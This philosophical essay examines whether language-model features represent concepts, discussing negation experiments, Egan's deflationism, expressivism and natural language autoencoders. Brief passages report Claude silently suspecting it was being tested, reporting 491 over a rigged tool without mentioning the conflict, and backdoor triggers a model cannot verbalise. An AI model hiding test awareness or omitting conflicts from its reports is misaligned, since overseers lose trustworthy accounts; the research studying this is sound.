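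A more promising reply is that the norms apply to the model's outputs because people use those outputs. The chip in a pocket calculator only moves electric charge around, but a display reading "7 + 5 = 13" is wrong because people do arithmetic with calculators. An engineer can therefore say that one part of the chip is supposed to carry the one and fails to. In the same way, the Texas features might have a role in working out capitals because people treat the model's answers as answers about capitals. On this view, a circuit isn't an inference by itself. Researchers still have to discover which internal states contributed to an answer and what they contributed, since the way people use the answer doesn't reveal either.

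### Asserted, denied and supposed

In the 1960s the British philosopher Peter Geach raised a problem for expressivists that can also be used to test features. If "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, it is puzzling that someone can say "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying. The words after "if" must still mean what they mean on their own. Otherwise we couldn't infer from the conditional and "lying is wrong" that getting your little brother to lie is wrong. So a sentence must keep its meaning even when nobody is asserting it.

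"The leaf is green", "The leaf is not green" and "If the leaf is green, it is alive" all involve the concept green. A feature that merely made the word "green" more likely would often cause wrong predictions after "The leaf is not green". A feature that contributed the concept should be available in all three cases, and other parts of the network should use it differently because of "not" or "if". A network could pass this test even if a single feature failed it, since some other state might carry the concept.

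Most of the experiments concern "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models gave the right answer the higher probability on 92–97% of prompts without a negation, but on only 45–58% of prompts with one. Adding the negation still shifted the odds towards the right answer in at least 95% of pairs, so the models weren't ignoring it.

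In Llama-3.1-8B, attention moves information about "not" to the negated phrase within the first few layers. Around layer 14, it passes on what looks like a new concept, promoting "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Another language model, used as a judge, found such words for more than 80% of the examples, but found signs that the network was suppressing the negated concept for only a little over 30%. Later attention often spoils the result by promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian".

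The word "gas" must contribute something for the network to get from "not gas" to "solid", so the network partly passes Geach's test. But "not gas" doesn't imply "solid", since liquids aren't gases either. On Brandom's account, "not $p$" is the weakest claim incompatible with $p$, so every claim incompatible with $p$ entails it. "It is solid" is incompatible with "it is a gas", but is a stronger claim than "it is not a gas". Judging by the words it promotes, the network seems to construct a typical alternative to a gas. This is enough to finish a sentence, but could lead to errors in an argument about everything that isn't a gas.

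In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a more serious failure with questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered the question correctly without the negation, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37–71% of the time. When it did change its answer, the new one was usually of the right kind, such as another city.

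Inside Gemma 3-12B, the negation weakens the attention that retrieves "Madrid", strengthens attention to the kind of answer required, and activates neurons that favour a particular candidate, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to favour similar candidates whichever answer the prompt excludes, so the model is especially likely to give the excluded answer when they favour it.

The network mostly retains the information that the answer should be a city when the question is negated, but it doesn't use "Madrid" to determine what to rule out. Yoon and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do use the original answer this way. The difference is clearest in the effect of confidence. The surer someone is that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the surer they should be that it is a wrong answer to the negated question. But the models were more likely to repeat an answer the more confident they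 had been in it. This is expected if "not" works by suppressing an answer, because a stronger answer is harder to suppress.

Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma to make a bigger correction when its original answer was more confident. The share of answers it changed rose from 58% to 97% on the dataset used for training, and from 47% to 85% on five others. This improvement doesn't show that the model now uses "Madrid" to decide what to exclude.

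Larger models may handle negation better in another respect. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes to tell true affirmative sentences from false ones and tested them on negated sentences about the same facts. A probe that had learned only that "Paris" goes with "France" would tend to get the negated sentences backwards. The probes beat chance on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is weak evidence, but the trend is encouraging. In Llama-3.1-8B the probes also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or", though less well for "or" on three topics. "Or" is the better case for Geach's purposes, since someone who says "It's in France or it's in Spain" asserts neither half.

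Learning from negated text raises a further problem. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained further on documents that flag a claim as false came to treat the claim as true. A reader on the forum LessWrong adds that models supposedly learn very different things from "X is not Y" and "The following is false: X is Y". A competent speaker would take both to rule out the same thing.

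There is less evidence about "if". Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave three models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. To test whether an activation carried the truth of the condition or just the answer, they took a prompt whose answer was "dog" and copied in an activation from a prompt with the opposite rule, where the number was also above 5 but the answer was "cat". In Gemma-3-4B, the answer stayed "dog" when they did this at layers 20–22, but nearly always changed to "cat" at layer 23. When they instead copied in an activation from a prompt with the original rule and a number that failed the condition, the answer changed at the earlier layers too. Layers 20–22 therefore seem to carry whether the condition holds, separately from the answer. A strict version of this result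 held in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

The step from the condition to the answer was less general. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a direction that switched "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had almost no effect on another pair of words, "fox" and "owl". They found no state that worked as a general-purpose "then". The condition in these prompts is also never merely supposed, because the new number settles whether it holds. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that swapping the second half of "If x, then z" rules inside GPT-2 changed the answer when done in early layers, but rarely in later ones. This shows when the network reads the rule, but not whether it treats "x" as unasserted.

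Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied 18 models without examining their internals. They put thousands of false claims in 19 forms and asked the models whether the claims were true. "Remember that London is the capital of France" was among the more persuasive forms, and "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" was among the least. So the models do treat a claim differently when nobody has asserted it. But the claim is in the second half of the conditional, and Geach's problem concerns the first half. In none of these experiments did researchers track a feature in an unasserted "if" clause and check whether the model reasons correctly from it.

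### Responding to norms and answering for them

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, applies Price's distinction to what models write rather than to their features. When a model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the sentence supports "Paris is in France" and rules out "Lyon is the capital". If the user replies that they meant Paris, Texas, the model revises its answer. Leighton concludes that models show in their outputs the competence that i-representation requires. That seems right for many outputs, but the experiments on negation show that this competence is uneven, especially in handling incompatible answers.

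Leighton treats it as disputed whether the outputs also e-represent the world. A thermometer would track the temperature even if nobody read it, but somebody has to redraw a map of Pittsburgh when the city builds a street. Leighton thinks sentences are like maps, and are about the world if people are entitled to treat them that way in a practice where others can challenge them, speakers withdraw errors, and observations can count against them. Other theories add requirements, such as a causal link to the things mentioned or a speaker's intention to communicate.

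Leighton's version of e-representation differs considerably from Price's. In Price's sense, a fuel gauge can have e-representations regardless of what anyone is entitled to think. Leighton makes e-representation a status that some i-representations acquire, so the two notions are no longer independent for sentences.

Leighton's distinction between norm-sensitive systems and norm-responsible agents is more useful here. A *norm-sensitive* system adjusts its behaviour to fit norms, while a *norm-responsible* agent also recognises that the norms bind it and answers for what it says. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a user tells it the capital is Canberra, the model apologises and corrects itself, but it may say "Sydney" again in a new conversation. It may also reason its way to opposite conclusions in separate conversations about whether an action is right, without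 any pressure to reconcile them. A stored memory lets it retrieve its earlier claim, but Leighton thinks that this isn't the same as treating the claim as its own. On this view models are only norm-sensitive, and the responsibility falls on the people who build, deploy and use them.

Models can also be sensitive to the norms that apply to other speakers. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests this with Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying something like "It's raining, but I don't believe it". Such a sentence can be true, so a rule that permitted any true statement would allow it. The paper examines what models expect a speaker called Robin to say in various situations, and finds that the models hold her to a stricter standard than literal truth.

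The repeated mistake about Sydney is weaker evidence than it looks. A person with severe amnesia might also repeat an error corrected the day before, and would still be answerable for what they said. Better evidence would be a model that has access to the record of its earlier claim and still treats the conflict as none of its concern. Leighton says that current models do this, and that better training won't close the gap because the difference between the two kinds of system is conceptual. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and we can't infer from a conceptual difference between sensitivity and responsibility which systems could come to have both.

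Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026) goes further and places models outside the practice. They produce sentences that people may take up as moves, but only people keep score. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. Better models don't change this, although they make it easier to forget. A machine could be inside the practice only if it held a position in which others could challenge and sanction it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position, but denies that any behavioural test could show that they have it.

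The same goes for anything researchers find inside a network. Fenoglio writes that a world model is "a representation without a practice", arguing against the view of Yann LeCun and others that machines will reach real intelligence by building richer internal models of the world. LeCun's design deliberately discards details that don't matter for prediction, but Fenoglio argues that this doesn't show a grasp of what is relevant, because the designers decide that when they set the system's objectives. By this reasoning, the board inside the Othello network has meaning only as something for people to interpret.

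This conclusion depends on Brandom's view that content comes from social practice, so it gives no independent reason to reject the view that a state can have content because training gave it the function of tracking something. The slogan would also apply to a person's mental map of their home town, since the person, not the map, takes part in social practice.

Leighton and Fenoglio agree that people are responsible for what models produce. They disagree about whether a system that responds to norms without answering for them is taking part, and this affects what the experiments can show. Leighton's view makes the way a model handles "not" relevant to how well it takes part, while Fenoglio's view rules out its being relevant to whether the model has any standing. This protects Fenoglio's criterion from counterexamples, but the criterion also can't distinguish a model that reasons well with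 "not" from one that keeps answering "Madrid".

### Encoding a regularity and using a content

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes three kinds of state. A state carries *natural information* when it tracks something in the weakest sense, as smoke tracks fire. A *statistical encoding*, such as an activation in a network, compresses the regularities in some data. A *content-manipulable representation* meets three further conditions. It is directed at a particular target. Later operations respond to what it is about, not just to its position in a statistical space. And it can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely to an observer.

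Complexity alone doesn't make an encoding a representation in this sense. Wu thinks language models perform well even though it isn't clear that they have made the transition from encoding to representation, and that existing theories can't explain how any system makes it. A theory based on natural selection, for example, starts with states that other parts of an organism already use as guides, but Wu wants to know how that use began.

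The condition about later operations is hard to apply. Every operation in a network responds to numbers, just as every operation in a brain responds to physical signals, so none responds to content *instead* of something physical. A more practical test is whether an operation still gives the right result when the content requires something other than the statistically usual result. The Texas features do well on this test because the later step followed the substituted features rather than the words of the prompt. So do the states in Gemma-3-4B that carry information about whether a number meets the condition, since they have the same effect when the rule, and therefore the answer, is reversed. The neurons that promote "Paris" regardless of what the model needs to exclude look more like an encoding of which answers are common.

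A state whose error counts as a failure for the network itself is harder to find. Zhou and colleagues' models sometimes wrote that an animal that cannot fly is a bird. When the researchers disabled the later attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, so on some prompts the later layers had overridden the right answer that the earlier layers favoured. This would be an error by the network's own standards only if some part of the network responded to the conflict by revising one side. In this experiment, the researchers noticed the conflict and decided which side was wrong.

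## What it means to say that a feature represents a concept

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "green". A colleague objects that the label should be "plants", because the feature is active for red maples but not for emeralds. They could agree about every measurement and still disagree about what would make "This feature represents green" true.

A *realist* takes the sentence to report a fact about the feature that would hold even if nobody had labelled it. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan offers a *deflationary* reading, on which the label is a comment that researchers add to help people see how a mechanism accomplishes a task. An *expressivist* would focus on what a researcher does by saying the sentence, which is roughly to tell others what they may expect from the feature and do with it.

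### Contents that don't depend on a label

Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* rejects Harding's requirement that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong, and gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent something. First, the state carries information about the thing. Second, the system can use that information. Third, using it enables behaviour related to the thing, and this behaviour holds up when circumstances change a little. Fourth, the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

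A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. A driver who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets, so for that driver the map represents only the streets. None of the four conditions depends on what anyone thinks the map represents.

A claim of this kind can be false, because a model might only be retrieving stored answers. Yetman uses an experiment by Patel and Pavlick to argue that models don't always do this. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes screens use, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then changed the pairs systematically, so that every code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, and the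 model scored 36%. With randomly shuffled pairs it scored 13%. A stored list of codes and names can't explain the 36% score.

This supports the claim that the model represents something about colours, but it is harder to show that a particular label for a feature is right. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes were right 72–97% of the time, but did much worse on negated versions of the statements, in some cases worse than chance. The probes had apparently detected something that usually accompanies truth. Yetman correctly replies that the activations still carry information about truth indirectly, but a realist who had labelled them "truth" would have to admit that the label was probably wrong.

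In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make the bolder claim that activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions, as sentences do. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, so they consider five conditions from rival theories: that the state carries information, causes behaviour, supports familiar patterns of reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, and results from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

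Their conclusion is safer because it doesn't depend on any one theory. But an activation could count as a representation under several theories that assign it different contents. The frog's internal state, for example, might represent "small dark moving thing" under a theory based on causes and "food" under a theory based on selection. So passing all five tests might not give researchers any reason to prefer one label.

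For a realist, a label is mistaken if it names something other than what the feature represents, even if nobody ever finds out. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that "widely believed by experts" might fit a supposed truth feature about as well as "true" does. A realist can say one of these labels is right and the other wrong. But if nothing in the model's training distinguished the two, the realist may have to accept that the feature's content is indeterminate.

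### Labels as a gloss on a mechanism

Egan is a realist about vehicles, the physical states that do the work, but not about their contents. Take a machine that adds. We can pair its physical states with numbers in such a way that being in the states paired with 2 and 3 causes it to enter the state paired with 5. If $p_n$ is the state paired with $n$, then in general

$$(p_n,\, p_m) \longrightarrow p_{n+m}.$$

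The arrow stands for a causal process in the machine. The pairing with numbers compactly describes how that process is organised.

For Egan, a full theory of a cognitive mechanism includes the mathematical function it computes, the steps it takes to compute that function, and what its states normally vary with in the environment. These are enough to explain why the mechanism succeeds or fails. The claim "this state represents a fly" belongs to a *gloss*, not to the theory. A gloss is an informal characterisation that links the mechanism to the ability people wanted to understand, such as catching flies. It also helps people follow what the system is doing, and early in a project it can stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet.

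Egan applies this to artificial neural networks, where patterns of activation count as representations if they causally contribute to some ability and researchers assign them contents. One could describe Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on Dallas and Austin entirely in terms of activations, connections and the passages that activate each feature. Calling some of the features "Texas" lets a reader see at once how the model gets to the right capital.

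The choice of gloss depends partly on what a scientist is trying to explain. "Fly" suits someone studying the frog's place among other species, and "small dark moving thing" suits someone studying how its visual system works. But scientists can't assign whatever content they like. Egan says nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as stock prices unless the states tracked the market.

A label can therefore be mistaken because the feature doesn't track what the label names, or because the label doesn't help explain the ability in question. Two labels can both be acceptable if they serve different purposes. Whether the system itself has made an error also depends on the gloss. In her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan writes that assigning a content lets people sort a mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. If a pebble sets off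 the frog's tongue, the frog has made a mistake under the gloss "fly", but perhaps not under "small dark moving thing".

Realists think Egan gives up on content too easily. Orlandi (2026) objects in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. The objection is fair against any argument that content doesn't exist because it is indeterminate. But Egan doesn't make content depend entirely on our interests. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she describes pragmatic considerations as supplementing objective ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether objective facts alone ever determine content.

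Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that content pragmatism is a stable position. Neander thinks that if content isn't real, the pragmatist agrees with the eliminativist that mental states have no contents, and differs only in finding it useful to talk as if they did. Egan would reply that the states and their causal roles are real, so the talk is about something. That distinguishes her from someone who treats representations as fictions, but not so clearly from someone who accepts the states and their causal roles but rejects the contents.

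### What a label lets people do

An electrician who writes "kitchen" beside a switch in a fuse box lets other people expect the kitchen to go dark when they turn the switch off. An expressivist could say that a researcher who labels a feature "green" does something similar. Colleagues can then expect the feature to be active on a passage about limes. They can also expect the model to describe the limes as red if they substitute a feature labelled "red", and to stop calling things green if they suppress the "green" feature. If these expectations fail, they can complain to the researcher, who then has to withdraw or narrow the label.

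A realist will answer that the fuse-box label works because of the wiring. The expressivist can agree, and can also accept that causes and correlations inside the network explain why a good feature label works. But people can describe wiring without the word "represents". When they use the word, they are, at least in part, adding a standard of correctness. Once they say that a feature represents green, they can call its activity on a red maple an error.

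Global expressivism resembles Egan's view, and someone could hold both, but Egan treats content as a special case. She would count "This activation contains 4,096 numbers" as part of her theory and "This activation represents Texas" as part of the gloss. A global expressivist would explain the meaning of both sentences by their use.

On the expressivist reading, a label is mistaken if it entitles people to expectations that they shouldn't have. "Green" is too broad a label for either of the two green features in Anthropic's notes, since anyone who relied on it would expect suppressing either feature to change the answer about grass. But an expressivist shouldn't say that "This feature represents green" *means* that the label is useful, because a label could have been useful in every experiment so far and still be wrong. Equating the two would confuse the circumstances in which people make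 a claim with the claim's content.

### Turning an activation into text

Most labels are a word or two long, which makes it hard to see where the readings differ. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for generating several short paragraphs about a single activation. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

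Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\big], \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

Here $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for $h$, and $R(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns to make $R(z)$ closer to $h$, while the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that help it do so. The researchers report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which works like the $R^2$ score that Gurnee and Tegmark used for their probes. Guessing the average activation every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

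The objective does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and write down what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these summaries, which brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Training on the objective itself then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

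A description can score highly without explaining what the activation represents. The reconstructor contains the early layers of the model under study, so it could recompute much the same activation if the verbalizer copied out the original passage. A score of 60–80% therefore doesn't mean that the descriptions are 60–80% correct. The descriptions do sometimes quote the passage, although they are too short to copy all of a long one.

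The style of the descriptions is also weak evidence, since the verbalizer learned it from another model's guesses. The reconstructions hardly get worse when someone paraphrases a description, shuffles its points or translates it into French. This is more informative, because it suggests that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meanings of the words rather than on a private code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about a carrot from Lindsey and colleagues' rhyming experiment, which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the activation at the line break. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers steered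 the model with the difference between them.

With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

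The rabbit edit might work just by promoting the word "mouse", which appears in the edited description. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than steering in a random direction did, even though the edit didn't specify a number to produce. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

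A realist takes the successful edits as evidence that the activation represented a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The failures needn't count against this, because the plan might be spread over several positions or the reconstructor might have garbled the edit. The expressivist has to treat the failures as limiting what people are entitled to expect from the label, at least until someone finds out when the edit works. Egan could accept the description as a gloss even with this success rate, if it helps people understand how the model finds a rhyme.

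### What the false details are wrong about

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For the poem, one description referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which didn't exist. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentions. Statements about a passage's theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even as the FVE rose.

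On the realist reading, these may not be mistakes about the activation. Perhaps the activation represents Korean records in general and the verbalizer invented the chronicle. Or perhaps the activation misrepresents the passage as mentioning the chronicle, in which case the verbalizer has correctly described the model's error. Checking the description against the passage can't distinguish the two, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results cover only statements about the text, not about the model's thinking.

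One relevant test is to delete a single statement from a description and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does, the statement was probably conveying something about the activation. Deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, so many of the false details are probably inventions. But deleting a false statement related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one, which suggests that even a wrong detail can carry information about the theme. The pattern is too noisy to settle individual cases.

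On Egan's reading, whether the invented chronicle matters depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants to know why the model continues in the style of a historian can ignore it, but someone who wants to know why the model cites a source can't. The expressivist would say that mentioning the chronicle entitles people to a false expectation, for example that the model would name it if asked what the passage mentioned. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to repeated statements. This advice in effect tells users which conclusions they may draw, and it works without anyone deciding what the activation really represents.

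### Computations that may have no label

In the examples so far, there has always been a state to label, but that may not be true of everything a network computes. A simple program might use a counter to record how many times it has repeated a step, even though the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a feature like this, someone who looked only at the passages that activated it would probably give it a misleading label.

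Other abilities may not depend on a feature for the relevant concept. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something *tacitly*, through how it is disposed to behave, without a separate state that stands for what it knows. A chess program might always move its knights correctly without any state that stands for the rule about knights. When AlphaZero, a program that searches through possible continuations, chooses one move over another, it may have a state that stands for the choice but none that stands for the reason.

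Looking for more features won't necessarily solve this. Suppose a network has three features for colours and three for shapes. A sparse autoencoder with room for nine features could learn one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". Each label would accurately predict when its feature was active, but the list wouldn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately. With enough room, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every example in its training data, which would explain nothing.

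These doubts don't apply to well-tested features, and there is good evidence that networks have many of them. But they do weaken the hope of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking whether any is dangerous. Finding a feature for deception may be useful, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model won't deceive people, because a tendency to deceive could come from many circuits working together. Natural language autoencoders have a similar limitation, since a model secretly trained to misbehave on a certain trigger may be unable to put that trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it.

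### Which uses of a label depend on realism

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned the language long before the reply began, and in one conversation "Russian" appeared before the user had mentioned vodka. This led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they then found such examples. Because they found the faulty data, their conclusion didn't depend on whether the activations really represented Russian or whether that was only a helpful gloss.

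Most practical uses of labels are like this. People can use labels to predict when a feature will be active, choose what to steer, propose explanations to check in some other way, and compare conditions. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test. They found this in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. Developers can use that result to design better tests, whichever of the three readings they accept.

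Even choosing between the labels "true" and "widely believed by experts" for a feature rarely requires realism about representation. The labels lead to different predictions about statements that experts get wrong, so anyone who relies on the feature has a reason to test it on those statements. A realist could insist that one label is correct even if both led to the same predictions in every possible test, but that fact would be of no use to anyone.

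Realism matters more when people want to judge the model. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where Claude gave the answer, and the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Separate evidence showed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. That causal finding is enough for someone who wants to fix the behaviour. But accusing the model of lying about the tool means claiming that it represented its report as false, and it would be strange if the truth of that claim depended on what the accuser was trying to explain.

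The same goes for moral questions. Goldstein and Levinstein care about representation partly because, on one important view, a being can be harmed only if it has desires that can go unsatisfied. If a system's desires depended partly on other people's purposes in describing it, whether it had been harmed would also depend on those purposes. Egan extends her account to human beliefs and desires, so the same would be true of people, and few would accept that about themselves. Expressivists are in a better position because they can say that what a system wants doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Ordinary speakers would say the same, and expressivists deny only that a special relation of representation explains what those speakers mean.

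## What global expressivism denies, and whether tracking refutes it

Global expressivists don't deny that some words track things, and Price gives tracking a place in his own explanations. People usually say "There's a tree in the garden" because there is a tree in the garden, and it is hard to see how anyone could explain the meaning of "tree" without mentioning this. The example would refute global expressivism if the view denied that words ever track things.

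Global expressivists accept that people represent things, much as an astronomer can say that the sun rises at six without using a rising sun to explain anything. They deny only that representation, reference and truth belong in the basic explanation of why a word means what it does, or of what makes a thought about trees a thought about trees.

Price describes the positive side of the view as the claim that content is "downstream" of use. Global expressivists think that, in every vocabulary, how people use a sentence explains what it means.

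Whether tracking is a problem for global expressivists depends on which notions count as "representational", and much of the dispute comes from different views about this. Simpson finds several in the literature. Some philosophers give a list, which usually includes truth, reference, description and belief. Others count any notion that connects a word with its subject matter. Price seems to mean notions general enough to help explain a whole class of expressions, as reference is supposed to do for names. Tracking connects "tree" with trees, so it is representational by the subject-matter standard. But plenty of names and predicates don't track anything, so tracking isn't representational by Price's standard.

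### Price's two arguments

Price's main target is the local expressivist Simon Blackburn. Price thinks that local expressivism is unstable and that Blackburn's own commitments should lead him to the global view. Simpson sets out two arguments for this. The first is "external", because it relies on minimalism, a separate doctrine that local expressivists tend to accept:

1. If minimalism holds for all representational notions, we can explain all words and thoughts without those notions.
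2. Local expressivists are committed to minimalism about all representational notions.
3. So local expressivists are committed to global expressivism.

The first premise follows from Price's definition of a minimalist about a notion as someone who denies that it has any significant role in a theory of language and thought. The second needs more support. Moral expressivists who want to call "Lying is wrong" true need an undemanding notion of truth. People also talk about moral facts and moral beliefs, so the notions of fact and belief seem to need the same treatment. Zhu (2024), in *Beyond ‘All or Some’*, quotes Blackburn's 1998 remark that "represents the facts" means no more than "is true". Someone who says this can't easily add that scientific sentences represent the facts in a deeper way, because they have already given a minimal meaning to the words they would need to say so.

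The "internal" argument relies on the success of moral expressivism itself:

1. If moral expressivism is true, we can explain moral language and thought without representational notions.
2. If we can explain moral language and thought without representational notions, we can explain all language and thought without them.
3. So if moral expressivism is true, global expressivism is true.

Price supports the second premise with the expressivist's explanation of why moral talk looks like a way of stating facts. People benefit from coordinating their attitudes to lying, and they can argue about an attitude more easily if they can put it in a declarative sentence that others can call true or false. He thinks this explanation should work even better for ordinary beliefs, which he describes as dispositions to behave in certain ways. People who disagree about where the river is have at least as much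 reason to argue about it as people who disagree about lying.

He adds a dilemma for anyone who thinks "Grass is green" has a further, genuinely representational feature. If the feature makes no difference to how people use the sentence, it is an "idle cog". If it does make a difference, moral sentences must lack something that ordinary assertions have, and moral expressivists have failed to explain why they behave like ordinary assertions.

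### From some vocabularies to all

Brandom shares much of Price's outlook, but he points out that showing some vocabularies to be non-representational doesn't show that all of them are. If $R(v)$ means that a vocabulary $v$ needs a representational explanation, the success of moral expressivism gives us only the first of these claims, and global expressivism is the second:

$$\neg\forall v\,R(v) \qquad\qquad \forall v\,\neg R(v)$$

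The expressivist's explanation of ethics doesn't show that the same explanation extends to everything else, just as finding that bacteria don't cause some illnesses doesn't show that they cause none. Price therefore needs a further reason to extend it, and Simpson argues that the reason Price gives covers language but not thought.

Moral expressivists explain the sentence "Lying is wrong" by the attitude it expresses, and then they have to explain the attitude. Suppose the first step generalises, so that we have declarative sentences about grass because it is useful to compare our beliefs about grass. We still need to know what makes a state the belief that grass is green rather than the belief that grass is tall. In the moral case, the expressivist can answer by describing disapproval, but that doesn't tell us how to describe a belief about grass without mentioning any link to grass. Simpson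 allows that a theory of beliefs as dispositions to act might do this, but whether it does doesn't depend on whether moral thoughts are attitudes.

Simpson also thinks that local expressivists can escape the dilemma. One feature of a belief is that it is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is a state that the world may or may not come to fit. If we need representation to explain this feature of scientific beliefs, a moral expressivist can say that moral attitudes lack it, so there is nothing to emulate. Other features might belong to both kinds of thought for different reasons. Scientific and moral convictions may feel similar, but the subject matter could explain the feeling of scientific convictions, while the nature of the attitude could explain the feeling of moral ones.

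Gibbard accepts that moral claims lack something. In a reply that Zhu quotes, he says that quasi-representation is like full representation in some ways but not in others, and "That's what makes it quasi". He doesn't think this makes ethics inferior. Facts about nature don't settle what to do, so one could just as well say that scientific language lacks something that ethical language has.

The internal argument gives expressivists a good reason to try their style of explanation on other vocabularies. It gives them a much weaker reason to expect that they will always succeed, and they seem least likely to succeed with words such as "tree".

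### Why minimalism doesn't reach tracking

Simpson objects to the external argument because local expressivists count tracking as representational but have no reason to be minimalists about it. Minimalism about truth is plausible because calling a claim true seems to add nothing to it. But saying that "tree" tracks trees gives a causal explanation, that the presence of trees causes people to use the word in certain ways, and this explanation could be false. For example, if the people in some village call every tall plant a "tree", their word tracks tall plants.

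If tracking is representational, the second premise of the external argument is false. The obvious repair is to adopt Price's standard and count only fully general notions as representational. Truth and reference still count, because truth is supposed to apply to all declarative sentences and reference to all names. Tracking is not general in this way, so it no longer counts, and the premise becomes much more plausible.

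Simpson's complaint about the repaired argument is that its conclusion no longer conflicts with local expressivism. Let $E(r,t)$ mean that a relation $r$ between words and things helps to explain the meaning of a term $t$. The repaired conclusion says that no single relation helps to explain every term:

$$\neg\exists r\,\forall t\;E(r,t).$$

Blackburn and Gibbard can happily agree. They reject the much stronger claim that no such relation helps to explain any term:

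$$\neg\exists r\,\exists t\;E(r,t).$$

The repaired version of the internal argument has a similar problem, because it becomes too easy to make. If we can explain "wrong" without any relation between the word and wrongness, then no single relation explains every predicate, and the argument is complete. Price wouldn't have needed to say anything about why people benefit from aligning their attitudes. Simpson takes this as a sign that Price meant the internal argument to prove something stronger.

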